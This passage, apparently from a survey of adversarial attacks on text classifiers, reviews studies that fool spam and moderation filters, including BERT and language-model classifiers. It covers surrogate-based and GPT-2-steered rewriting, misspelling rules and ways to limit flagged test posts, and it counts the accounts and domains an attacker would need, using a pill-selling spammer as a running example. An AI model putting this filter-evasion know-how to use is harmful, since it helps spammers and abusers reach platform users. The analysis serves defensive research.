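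SEP-Attack's tests on commercial services are closer to a real attacker's situation, because the surrogates are unlikely to have had the same training data as Google's or Alibaba's sentiment services. On 100 Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 75.3 percent of the time against Google and 64.1 percent against Alibaba. Against three general-purpose language models told to classify Yelp reviews, it succeeded between 64.4 and 72.9 percent of the time. These rates are about 18 to 29 points below the 93.0 percent for BERT. The models differ in other ways too, but one would expect a drop of this size when the surrogate and target are trained on different reviews.

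The results on Google and Alibaba come from few texts. The percentages are consistent with 97 reviews that Google had first classified correctly and 92 that Alibaba had. If those counts are right, SEP-Attack fooled Alibaba with only four more reviews than the best query-based attack, which succeeded on 59.8 percent. On Google, SEP-Attack's lead over the best query-based attack, 75.3 percent against 37.1 percent, is too large to be due to chance.

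An operator can reduce the success rate by training the classifier on altered texts. For BERT, this lowered the rate on news items from 58.8 to 33.3 percent, but on IMDB the rate was still 85.4 percent. An attacker can change more words in a longer text, since 15 percent of the words is 30 in a 200-word review but six in a 40-word forum post.

### Surrogates built from the attacker's own texts

SEP-Attack needs surrogates trained on labelled examples. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes VDBA, an attack that needs no labels and uses only the "victim texts", which are the texts the attacker wants to alter.

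The program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the lists into two groups of similar texts. It then trains a surrogate to tell the groups apart, using them as makeshift categories. The idea is that altering a text enough to change its coarse category will usually change its finer category too. In image classification, for example, if the surrogate no longer classifies an altered picture of a corgi as a dog, the target probably won't classify it as a corgi.

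A neutral review near the border between the groups may fall into the positive group, and moving it to the negative group may leave the target's label at "neutral". VDBA therefore divides each group again and trains further surrogates on the parts, eight in all. It runs five existing attacks on each surrogate, which gives up to 40 candidates per text. It discards those that lower the surrogate's confidence by less than 0.35 or whose similarity to the original is below 0.85, then scores the rest as three times the drop in confidence plus the similarity. Only the candidate with the highest score goes to the target, so the results are for a single attempt per text.

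On reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, VDBA fooled two BERT-like targets with 52.1 and 45.0 percent of texts. On short messages labelled with six emotions, it fooled the same targets with 43.2 and 42.1 percent. Against the language model GPT-4o, the rates were 35.4 and 27.7 percent.

Wang and colleagues divide by all altered texts, including any that the target had misclassified before they were altered, so these figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense. A target with many categories is also easier to push into a different answer, and a spam filter often has only two. The rate was 45.0 percent for a target trained on film reviews with five grades, 85.7 percent for one trained on 28 emotions, and 33.8 percent for one trained on financial news with three categories. It was 19.4 percent for a target trained on a different task, sorting questions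 by type.

Wang and colleagues also chose their settings using information that their attacker would lack. They compared different numbers of groups, rounds and attack methods by their success against the target. Using four rounds of dividing the groups instead of three, for example, raised the success rate on reviews from 45.0 to 58.4 percent but made the altered texts less similar to the originals. An attacker with no queries could only guess the settings or copy ones that worked on someone else's model.

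In the experiments, VDBA was given the complete test collections of 2,210 reviews and 2,000 emotional messages, which contained every category. The pill seller wrote the advertisements and has as many as needed, but they may all belong to one category. If the seller supplies only slimming advertisements, the program will still find two groups, but these may be long and short posts, or pills and teas. A surrogate trained to separate such groups would not learn what makes a post look like spam.

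The seller would have to add ordinary posts, and can copy them from a public forum. These posts have passed the filter, so they show what kind of text it accepts without the seller submitting anything. But the seller then already knows which texts are advertisements and can train an ordinary surrogate with those labels, so VDBA's grouping step would add little. With private email, the seller can't copy other people's ordinary messages in this way.

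Wang and colleagues also tested attackers with fewer texts. With five texts, the rates were between 27.4 and 45.3 percent. For an attacker with a single text, they assumed that the text reveals the general subject, and trained the surrogates on a public collection about that subject. The rates were then between 30.2 and 50.4 percent, often nearly as high as with the full set of texts. The equivalent for spam would be an old public spam collection. Na and colleagues measured very low rates with independently gathered spam collections, which suggests that this would help much less, although they tested a different attack.

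*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, by some of the same researchers, describes a related method that is not zero-query, because it first submits 50 texts to the target. It groups these texts by the target's answers as well as by their content. Its success rate is at most 50.8 percent on targets whose set of answers varies.

### Mismatched data, architecture and class balance

An attacker without access to the target doesn't know how much the surrogate differs from it. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible differences by three properties: the source of the training data, the balance between categories in that data, and the model's architecture. Each can match the target's or differ, which gives eight cases. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses four of them to test programs that recognise faked images. SEP-Attack's main experiments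 probably belong to the case where only the architecture differs, whereas a real spammer can expect all three properties to differ.

Alecci and colleagues tested the cases on images and mentioned spam and hate speech only as motivation. For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of pictures from Google and another from Bing. They trained 72 models on these sets, using three architectures and four levels of balance, and tested whether pictures made to fool one model also fooled the others.

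Attacks worked best when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if their pictures came from different search engines, and mostly failed when the architectures differed. The source of the pictures had a smaller effect, which was clearest in the task of telling men from women. But Alecci and colleagues had cleaned both sets by hand in the same way, which removes some of the differences that two independent organisations would produce. Two spam collections can differ much more, in period, language, products and what their labellers counted as spam.

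When only 20 percent of the target's training pictures belonged to one category, a picture from that category was easy to disguise, whatever the surrogate's class balance, but one from the larger category was very hard to disguise. If the same holds for text, a forum whose training data contain few spam posts would be more exposed than an email provider with plenty of spam to train on. An operator can check this by training the same filter with different shares of spam and attacking each version.

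Target models that performed their task poorly were also easier to fool. The attacks transferred well when the task was telling men from women, where the models made the most mistakes, and badly when it was telling bicycles from motorbikes, which the models did almost perfectly. Results on an easy benchmark may therefore underestimate the risk for a filter that has to judge ambiguous posts.

Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple alterations that need no surrogate, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. These were usually weaker than attacks calculated on a surrogate, but did better in 24 to 30 percent of comparisons, depending on the task. In most of those cases, the surrogate and target had different architectures. The black square was the most effective alteration, but it also damaged the picture most.

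## Text generators and fixed rewriting rules

Attacks such as SEP-Attack look for a suitable substitute for each word in each post. The pill seller could instead have a language model write new sentences, or make the same kind of change to every post, such as inserting extra letters into suspicious words. Neither approach requires querying the target, although some published experiments did query it.

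### How Q-faker steers a language model

Na and colleagues tested Q-faker under the strict terms described earlier. It builds on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. They turned GPT-2 into a surrogate classifier by adding a single layer with about 1,000 adjustable numbers, and trained only that layer. They used a different collection of texts from the one used to train the target. For a filter trained on the SpamAssassin project's public email archive, for example, they trained the surrogate on a collection based on the mailboxes of the energy company Enron.

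To alter a text, the program keeps the first half and has GPT-2 write a new second half of about the same length. As GPT-2 writes, it stores numbers that represent the text so far and uses them to predict the next word. Q-faker shifts these numbers in the direction that increases the surrogate's error:

*h′ = h + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖*

*h* stands for the stored numbers, *L* for the surrogate's error and *∇L* for the gradient of that error. The formula divides the gradient by its length, so the gradient determines only the direction of each step, and every step has the same size, *α* = 0.06. After ten steps, GPT-2 predicts the next word from the shifted numbers.

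Steering can push GPT-2 towards words that don't fit the sentence. Q-faker therefore mixes the steered prediction with the original one:

*P(x) = p(x)^(1 − λ) · q(x)^λ*

The unmodified GPT-2 gives the word *x* the probability *p(x)*, the steered one gives it *q(x)*, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The program rescales the values of *P* for all possible words so that they add up to one, then draws the next word at random according to these probabilities.

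Suppose the text so far ends with "order today from our", and the unmodified model gives "shop" a probability of 0.20 and "garden" 0.001, while the steered model gives "shop" 0.02 and "garden" 0.10.

| *λ* | *P* for "shop" | *P* for "garden" | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.001 | "shop", by a factor of 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.010 | "shop", by a factor of 6.3 |
| 0.97 | 0.021 | 0.087 | "garden", by a factor of 4.1 |
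| 1 | 0.020 | 0.100 | "garden", by a factor of 5 |

Na and colleagues set *λ* to 0.97, which leaves the unmodified model little influence. The exact balance doesn't seem to matter much, since raising *λ* increased the success rate only slightly on Jigsaw, a dataset used to train toxicity filters. Keeping less than half of the original text also increased the success rate, but changed the meaning much more. Much of the attack's effect may therefore come from replacing half of the text, whether or not a surrogate guides the replacement.

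### Learning from earlier attacks

CT-GAT, which Lv and colleagues published in 2023, also uses a language model but trains it on the results of earlier attacks. According to Na and colleagues, the training data consisted of 1.5 million adversarial texts that various attack programs had produced against various models. The language model, which has 406 million parameters, learns from these examples to turn an ordinary text into one that resembles an adversarial text. It can then rewrite new texts without querying the target.

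CT-GAT takes a lot of work to prepare because someone first has to run all those earlier attacks. Q-faker needed only about 200,000 labelled texts and the training of one small layer. CT-GAT also learns to make the same kinds of changes as the attacks it imitates. In one example from Na and colleagues, it scattered typing errors across a sentence about two Enron managers, and a reader would notice at once that something was wrong.

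### Results with ten queries or none

Na and colleagues attacked eight BERT-based targets with 1,000 texts each. Q-faker had one attempt per text. Five query-based attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, had up to ten queries, and CT-GAT could try up to ten versions. The table gives the success rates in percent for four of the targets.

| Training collection | Task | Average length | Best query-based attack | CT-GAT | Q-faker |
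|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | spam | 309 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Enron | spam | 312 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| FAS | sensitive information | 29 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| EDENCE | sensitive information | 22 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 54.6 |

Filters for sensitive information are meant to stop confidential material, such as product plans, from leaving a company.

The query-based attacks almost never succeeded on spam because ten queries weren't enough to finish their preparatory steps. TextFooler would need about 309 queries to rank the words of an average SpamAssassin email. Even the toxic posts in the HSOL collection, which average 14 words, were mostly too long. TextFooler succeeded on 0.2 percent of them, and DeepWordBug, the best of the four query-based attacks with known HSOL results, succeeded on 7.1 percent.

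These attacks were designed for budgets of hundreds of queries, so these rates don't prove that ten queries are harmless. An attacker who expects only ten can do the ranking on a surrogate and use the ten queries to test finished texts.

CT-GAT doesn't use the target's answers, so its ten attempts are final submissions rather than queries. Na and colleagues report that it needed an average of 9.94 attempts on the SpamAssassin emails. This average probably counts each failure as ten attempts, in which case the successes took only four or five. If it covered only successes, nearly all of them would have come on the last attempt, which is implausible for a method that doesn't use feedback. The averages for the query-based attacks appear to cover only successes, so they aren't comparable with CT-GAT's.

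On HSOL, CT-GAT beat Q-faker by about 2.7 percentage points. Lv and colleagues had trained CT-GAT on HSOL, whereas Q-faker's surrogate had to learn from another dataset. In a separate test, Q-faker fooled a CNN with 49.4 percent of the HSOL posts. It was also tested on four small language models with no special training for the task, and fooled three of them with 42.5 to 43.9 percent of the posts and the fourth with 8.8 percent.

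The success rates may include harmless texts that the filter wrongly flagged, a result no attacker would want. Na and colleagues count any change of category as a success, and they drew their 1,000 texts at random from each test collection, so the samples may have included harmless texts.

### Why the spam filters resisted

Length is the most obvious difference between the tasks. Q-faker leaves about 154 words of a typical spam email unchanged, but only 11 words of a typical EDENCE text. If the first 154 words contain enough evidence of spam, the filter will probably catch the email whatever GPT-2 adds.

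The attack did seven times better on the SpamAssassin emails than on the Enron emails. The emails in both sets are equally long, so length can't explain the difference, but the amount of training data might. In the Enron test, the target was trained on 16,159 emails and the surrogate on only 2,081. In the SpamAssassin test, these numbers were reversed.

The spam targets were also very accurate before the attacks, at 98.4 and 99.6 percent. However, high accuracy alone gave little protection. The FAS target classified 97.4 percent of unaltered texts correctly, yet 43.3 percent of the attacks on it succeeded.

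Part of the resistance came from the type of model. When Na and colleagues replaced the BERT target with a CNN, Q-faker's success rate on the SpamAssassin emails rose from 5.1 to 23.5 percent. The four small language models were harder to fool than the CNN, with rates between 2.9 and 13.0 percent, but one of them classified only 63.2 percent of the unaltered emails correctly, which would make it a poor spam filter.

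A filter with several forbidden categories might be even harder to fool, because the spammer would have to get the text classified in the one permitted category. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, attacks that aim for one particular category transfer much less well than attacks that only need any wrong answer.

### Whether the message survives

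Q-faker's altered texts are fluent, and on a collection of Amazon reviews they contained slightly fewer grammatical errors than the originals. But a fluent second half may be largely unrelated to the half it replaces.

Na and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that gives closer matches higher scores. On the Amazon reviews, Q-faker's successful texts averaged 0.75, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for two attacks that replace words. On three other collections, including HSOL and Jigsaw, the two other attacks scored between 0.76 and 0.84, while Q-faker scored between 0.53 and 0.57, which is low for texts whose first half is unchanged.

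In the example about the two Enron managers, Q-faker changed "part of enrons office of the chairman" to "part of the same enrons group". The new version reads naturally but omits the office where they worked. That detail may be what made the original sentence sensitive, in which case the filter was right to let the new version through.

Na and colleagues also asked four people to judge 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two collections. For the FAS texts, the judges chose the correct category for 84 percent of the originals and 82 percent of the altered versions. For the other collection, the figures were 97 and 94 percent. The judges rated how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning at 3.84 and 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5.

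It is unclear whether the second collection contained spam, because the description of the experiment names HSOL while the table of results names SpamAssassin. Only about 50 altered SpamAssassin emails fooled the filter. If the collection was SpamAssassin, a sample of 50 pairs would have included nearly all of those emails if it was drawn only from them, or hardly any if it was drawn from all the altered emails.

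A reader may correctly recognise an email as spam even though it has lost its original message and now advertises something else. If the pill seller's 40-word post ends with the link to the shop, Q-faker removes the link along with the second half. The seller can add the link back, but the filter then classifies a different text from the one GPT-2 produced. The share of spam emails that passed the filter and still delivered their message was therefore probably below 5.1 percent.

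### Emails written from scratch

A spammer can also have a language model write the whole message. Hotoğlu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 500 spam emails and 500 ordinary ones. They gave these to six filters they had trained on the Enron collection. GPT-3.5 received no feedback from the filters, so the test involved no queries.

On unaltered Enron emails, the six filters were between 97.2 and 99.1 percent accurate. On the GPT-3.5 emails, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, dropped to 71.0 percent, an LSTM to 45.6 percent, and the other four to between 32.2 and 39.8 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, since half the emails were spam.

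Results below 50 percent suggest that the filters had learned patterns in the Enron collection that don't apply to other email. Hotoğlu and colleagues call their training collections relatively outdated. The prompts were also unsubtle; a typical one specified an offer too good to be true and a suspicious link.

The accuracy figures also don't measure how much spam got through. DistilBERT misclassified 290 of the 1,000 emails, so the share of spam that passed could be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were ordinary emails, to 58 percent, if all were spam. An operator would respond very differently to those two results.

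GPT-3.5 wrote new emails rather than new versions of emails that the filters had caught, so the experiment doesn't yield an attack success rate. To measure one, a tester would start with spam that the filter catches and have a current model rewrite each email once, keeping the offer and the link. People would check whether each rewrite still conveyed the original message, and the tester would then count how many passed the filter. The tester should also have the model rewrite some ordinary emails. If the filter starts to flag those, or accepts everything the model writes, it is probably reacting to the model's style rather than to the offer.

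### Choosing words for fixed changes

Fixed changes don't require a language model. A spammer can delete suspicious words, misspell them, replace them with synonyms or add a harmless sentence. Yuan and colleagues derived a more elaborate set of replacement rules from six models.

The spammer still has to decide which words to change. Hotoğlu and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words and described their attacks as black-box, but the scores require different kinds of access.

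| Score | Method | Access to the scored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-one score | Replace each word in turn with an unknown one and note how the filter's score changes | One query per word of each email, plus one for the original |
| Spam weight | Submit each word on its own and note its score | One query per different word, after which the list works for any email |
| Attention weight | Read from inside the filter how strongly it attends to each word | The filter's internal values |

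The attention weights need no word-by-word queries, but an attacker can't read them from a black box. Hotoğlu and colleagues computed the other two scores by querying their LSTM filter, so the results against the LSTM itself come from an attack with queries. Against the five other filters, the LSTM acted as a surrogate, so the attack made no queries to the target. But all six filters were trained on the same emails, so the attacker's training data matched the target's completely.

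### What the fixed changes achieved

The table shows the accuracy of the six filters, in percent, after Hotoğlu and colleagues used spam weights to choose which words to alter. They altered words amounting to 3 percent of the Enron collection. For the misspellings, they inserted random letters equal to 30 percent of each word's length. The dense filter is a simple neural network that connects every input to every unit in the next layer, and the attention filter is an LSTM with an extra layer that weights the words.

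| Filter | Unaltered | Words deleted | Letters inserted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 96.3 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 96.8 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 97.1 |
| Attention | 99.1 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 97.4 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 96.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 93.8 |

These accuracy figures cover both spam and ordinary email, so they are not attack success rates. Deleting words caused the LSTM to make additional errors on about a third of all emails. If all of those errors were missed spam, about 65 percent of the spam got past the filter.

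Inserting letters into a word had almost the same effect as deleting it for every filter except DistilBERT. The other filters process whole words and probably can't identify a misspelled one. A human reader may still recognise it, so misspelling is more useful to a spammer than deletion. DistilBERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, which seem to affect its classification more adversely than a missing word does.

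How Hotoğlu and colleagues chose the words greatly affected the attack's success. When they used the replace-one score or attention weights, deleting the chosen words left every filter at least 88 percent accurate. Spam weights worked best, even though they ignore a word's context. They took less than a minute to calculate, whereas the replace-one scores took hours.

Replacing words with synonyms did little damage, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms. TextFooler and similar attacks do much more damage with synonyms by testing many candidates for each text. The most damaging word change was replacing words with the filter's own marker for unknown words, which cut the accuracy of both the LSTM and DistilBERT to 55.4 percent. A sender normally can't insert this internal marker into an email, so the result is better evidence of how the filters behave than of what spammers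 can do.

Adding an ordinary sentence keeps the advertisement intact, but a single sentence had little effect. The accuracy of five filters stayed between 91.2 and 98.4 percent. The results table gives 59.3 percent for the CNN, which contradicts the study's statement that all the filters resisted this attack well. The CNN's results for added ordinary sentences and added spam sentences may have been swapped. If so, the correct figure is 91.4 percent. A small effect fits Lowd and Meek's calculations, in which a hypothetical spammer had to add more than 100 words.

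Hotoğlu and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam. Deleting words is a particular problem because the words that most strongly suggest spam may include the product's name.

### Normalisation and retraining

Operators can undo some fixed changes through input normalisation, which converts a text to a standard form before the classifier reads it. A program can change capitals to lower case, remove invisible characters and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with the usual ones. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite experiments by Boucher and colleagues in which invisible and look-alike characters severely impaired vulnerable models. One rule can reverse a given substitution in every message the spammer sends.

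Random extra letters are harder to remove because no fixed rule recovers the original word. Spelling correction relies on guesswork and may also wrongly change names and slang. The study's preprocessing converted text to lowercase and reduced words to their base forms, but this didn't protect the six filters from inserted letters. It also removed all links, which are valuable evidence in real spam filters.

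Normalisation can also destroy evidence. Ordinary senders rarely put invisible characters inside words, so an email with 30 of them is suspicious whatever its wording. The program should therefore count its corrections and pass the total to the classifier.

Retraining on reported spam, which restored Lowd and Meek's filters, works well against a rewriting rule that leaves the same traces in every message. The operator can also apply known rules to old spam and train on the results before any spammer uses those rules. Such training will help a filter based only on whole words less against random misspellings, because the next email contains different ones. A filter based on characters or word fragments has a better chance of learning what the misspellings have in common.

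A normalisation program has little to correct in Q-faker's output, because the spelling and grammar are mostly sound. Q-faker was also harder to detect than BERT-Attack, a word-replacement attack, for a detector that looks for suspicious changes in a classifier's scores. Na and colleagues report the detector's F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most altered texts and raises few false alarms. On the Amazon reviews, the score was 82.1 percent for BERT-Attack and 51.8 percent for Q-faker.

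A filter that evaluates parts of a message separately may do better. Jorgensen and colleagues, as summarised by Hotoğlu and colleagues, divided each email into segments and trained a classifier on these groups of segments, so that ordinary text in one segment would do less to offset an advertisement in another. They designed this defence against good word attacks, but it might also work against Q-faker, which leaves the first half of every spam email unchanged.

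## What a test message costs the attacker

An attacker who relies on a surrogate or a text generator needs no test messages, but may get very little spam past a filter trained on other data. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on what the attacker loses with each test. Most papers on query-based attacks count all queries equally, but on a service that punishes bad posts, a test that the filter catches can do the attacker far more harm than one that it lets through.

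### Two prices for a query

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count the two kinds separately. They call a query flagged if the target classifies it as bad. The cost of an attack is then

*cost = Q · c₀ + F · c₁*

*Q* is the total number of queries, *F* is the number of flagged ones, *c₀* is the base cost of any query, and *c₁* is the additional cost of a flagged one. The base cost includes bandwidth and time spent waiting for a posting limit to reset. A flagged query may also get the attacker's account suspended or their internet address blocked.

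Suppose *c₀* is 1 and *c₁* is 1,000. An attack with 100 queries, half of them flagged, costs (100 × 1) + (50 × 1,000) = 50,100. Avoiding the 50 unflagged queries would save 0.1 percent, while avoiding half of the flagged ones would save about 50 percent. An attacker on a moderated service therefore benefits from sending many extra unflagged queries if doing so avoids a few flagged ones.

Whether a query counts as flagged depends only on the target's decision. A harmless puppy photo that the filter mistakes for forbidden content is a flagged query, and an advertisement that gets through is not.

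The formula gives a zero-query attack a cost of zero, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues call transfer attacks perfectly stealthy. But the final submission can also fail, and the operator will then punish it like any other bad post. A fair comparison has to count failed final submissions as well as flagged queries.

### How often the filter catches a test

Debenedetti and colleagues measured the share of queries that were flagged in several hard-label attacks on an image classifier. The images showed ordinary objects and animals, so the researchers treated each image's original category as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to find a small enough alteration.

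| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

The first four attacks limit the total change to the picture, while RayS limits the change to any one pixel, so its query count isn't directly comparable with theirs.

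These attacks look for the border between two categories, often by testing a point halfway between a forbidden picture and a permitted one, then repeatedly halving the remaining distance. About half of the tests therefore land on the forbidden side.

An attacker can avoid most flagged queries by starting at the permitted picture and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps until the filter flags one. If there are 1,000 steps between the two pictures, repeatedly halving the remaining range takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Going step by step may take 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can take large steps first and small ones near the border, which takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

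When Debenedetti and colleagues changed RayS in this way and tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images, the number of flagged queries fell from 172 to 79, while the total rose from 225 to 311. The same idea worked less well for HopSkipJump, where it reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but required more than a million unflagged ones. Changing HopSkipJump therefore helps the attacker only if a flagged query is more than about 3,300 times as harmful to them as an unflagged one.

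They ran no tests on text, where the steps are words. Lowd and Meek's search for good words begins similarly, with a legitimate message. Reaching the threshold with a 40-word post takes at most 40 queries, only one of them flagged. But when the program then tests dictionary words, every word that doesn't help produces another flagged query. Starting from a harmless text therefore doesn't guarantee that most queries will pass.

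Score-based attacks usually do worse because, like TextFooler, they start from the harmful text and try to lower its score. Debenedetti and colleagues expect nearly all of these attacks' queries to be flagged.

### Strikes on Facebook and Instagram

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the costs of flagged and unflagged queries from the rules of Facebook and X, formerly Twitter, in October 2023. Facebook restricted users from posting for a day after seven violations, but let them upload 1,000 photos to a single album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that an unflagged query costs between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much as a flagged one. This assumes that an attack lasts a few days at most and that new accounts are the attacker's main expense. At seven flagged queries per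 account, the original RayS attack on the commercial detector would have used 25 accounts and the changed version 12.

Facebook's penalties were harsher before 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Meta used to be quick to block accounts for a month, then switched to explaining to users why it had removed their posts. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, updated in November 2024, lists these penalties for most violations on Facebook:

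| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | warning |
| 2 to 6 | temporary loss of certain features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | no posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | the same for 3 days |
| 9 | the same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | the same for 30 days |

The seventh strike therefore stops an account from posting for one day, so treating the account as used up at that point overstates the attacker's loss. An attacker who waits out the restrictions can reach the tenth strike after a total of 11 days without posting. For a seller who advertises in gardening groups, however, the account may lose much of its value at the second strike.

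Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, gives a different number, five strikes, after which Meta may impose further 30-day restrictions or remove the account, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, criticises this contradiction. Meta told the Board that it disables accounts automatically at a certain number of strikes, with a separate threshold for severe ones, but its public pages don't give either number.

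Meta also counts strikes on Instagram, but it told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend accounts there. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers. The account in the Board's case had received ten of these restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, and was still below the threshold for automatic removal when Meta disabled it over threats against a journalist. An attacker with too few followers to broadcast live therefore loses nothing useful until Meta disables the account.

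A removed post doesn't always result in a strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), this depends on the content's severity, its context and when the user posted it. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user of each removal, it may count them as one strike, and all strikes expire after a year. For several policies, users can erase their first strike by completing a short exercise, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*.

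Other rules increase an attacker's losses from flagged queries. A single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can get an account disabled. Meta also disables accounts that people create to get around its restrictions. In the Oversight Board's case, it disabled other accounts linked to the same user. An attacker with 15 accounts may therefore lose several because of strikes against one.

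### Posting limits on X

X has changed its posting limits more than its penalties. Unverified accounts can now publish 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, with smaller limits for each half hour. According to heise online's *X*, the old limit of 2,400 posts still applied to all users on 5 May 2026, and the new one affects users without a paid subscription. The old figure still appears further down on X's help page.

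This undermines the estimated cost ratio. Suppose an attack lasts three days and an account survives seven flagged posts. At 2,400 posts a day, the account can send 7,200 posts, or about 1,000 for each flagged one. At 50 a day, it can send 150, or about 21 for each flagged one. If replies work equally well as tests, the total rises to 750, or about 107 for each flagged one. An unflagged post from a free account thus costs between about a twentieth and a hundredth as much as a flagged post, rather than a thousandth or less.

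A free X account is also limited to 50 original posts a day. At that rate, the 228 to 357 queries that TextFooler needed on average for short news items would take five to eight days, even if X ignored every violation. Methods that avoid flagged queries by sending thousands of harmless ones would take months or require many accounts.

X's penalties range from restricting one post to banning its author. According to *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy*, X immediately and permanently suspends accounts for some violations, and for others removes the post or temporarily limits posting. *Our range of enforcement options* also lists limiting a post's visibility. X may exclude the post from search results and timelines, or show it only on the author's profile, according to its *California Terms of Service Report*. X first used these visibility labels for hateful conduct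 and later extended them to abuse and harassment, violent content and posts that violate its rules on civic processes. If X penalises only the post, the attacker can use the account again for the next test.

### How many accounts a text attack uses

Suppose a forum's filter catches an attacker's threatening message. The attacker uses a program to reword it until a version passes on the hundredth attempt, after 99 flagged queries. If the forum closes each account at its seventh strike, the attacker needs 15 accounts (99/7 ≈ 14.1, rounded up). In general, the number of accounts is *F/s* rounded up, where *F* is the number of flagged queries and *s* is the number of strikes after which the forum closes an account or the attacker abandons it.

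The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes them, mostly one at a time.

| Assumption | Strikes received | Strikes per account | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case, 100 queries | 99 | 7 | 15 |
| Operator closes accounts at the fifth strike | 99 | 5 | 20 |
| Attacker waits and uses accounts up to the tenth strike | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| One violation closes an account | 99 | 1 | 99 |
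| One removal in three brings a strike | 33 | 7 | 5 |
| Attack succeeds after 20 queries | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Attack starts from harmless text, half of queries flagged | 50 | 7 | 8 |
| Attack starts from harmless text, 10 queries flagged | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Operator removes posts without giving strikes | 0 | – | 1 |

The tests in the last row are the cheapest, but may also be the least informative, especially if the forum hides posts without telling their authors.

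The fifth row is probably more realistic than the first for a large platform, because a strike depends on the enforcement software, the human reviewers and the rules for counting, as well as the classifier's decision to flag a query. On the gardening forum, though, a moderator who sees a two-hour-old account advertise slimming pills may close it after one post. The seller then needs 99 accounts for the same attack, which is tedious even if the forum has no sophisticated detection system.

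All these counts depend on the operator judging each post separately and not noticing that 99 similar posts came from one person. Stateful detection is designed to notice such patterns.

### What an account is worth

Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers can buy accounts, but don't give a price. If an account costs *a* dollars and lasts for *s* strikes, each flagged query costs *a/s*. At a made-up price of 50 cents per account, the 15 accounts in the basic case cost $7.50, or about 7 cents per flagged query. At $20 per account, they cost $300.

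A seller who earns $5 on each pack of pills recovers the cost of the cheap accounts with two sales and the cost of the expensive ones with 60. The cheap accounts are worth buying even for one successful post, but the expensive ones are worth it only if the seller can use the wording many times before the operator retrains the filter on it.

The attacker may also have to buy spare accounts, because some may stop working before they send a single test message. X may lock an account until its owner provides a phone number, and it doesn't allow people it has permanently suspended to create new accounts. X's *Authenticity* (2025) also bans mass-registered accounts. If one in three bought accounts fails before sending a test, the attacker needs about 23 to get 15 usable ones.

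An account with a good history, like the trusted one in the gardening forum example, may be more valuable for sending the final submission than for testing. An attacker with one such account and many cheap ones would run the tests on the cheap ones, although the results would then partly reflect those accounts' poor standing.

### Email domains and complaint rates

When a sender uses its own servers or another company's, the receiving email provider has no account to restrict. It instead judges the domain and IP address the message comes from, and a bad reputation affects everything the sender mails later. A spammer can register a new domain, but it starts without any history of wanted mail.

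Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google applies them to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail addresses. These senders must authenticate their mail to prove that it comes from their domain, and let people unsubscribe from advertising with one click. Both companies require them to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent, and Google advises staying below 0.1 percent. In May 2025, Microsoft began requiring authentication from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes.

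If all 5,000 messages reach the inbox, a complaint rate of 0.1 percent is five complaints and 0.3 percent is 15. If one in 200 recipients reports the pill advertisement, there are 25 complaints, a rate of 0.5 percent, which is well over the limit. The spammer has evaded the text classifier, but the resulting complaints have damaged the domain's reputation.

Google calculates the rate from mail that reached the inbox, so a test message that goes straight to the spam folder doesn't raise it. Email therefore needs a third term in the cost formula:

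*cost = Q · c₀ + F · c₁ + R · c₂*

*R* is the number of messages that recipients report, and *c₂* is the cost of each report. The second term doesn't drop to zero, because a provider can lower a domain's reputation when its filter catches the domain's mail. But outsiders can't look up how much one caught message lowers that reputation, so they have no figure comparable to seven strikes per account.

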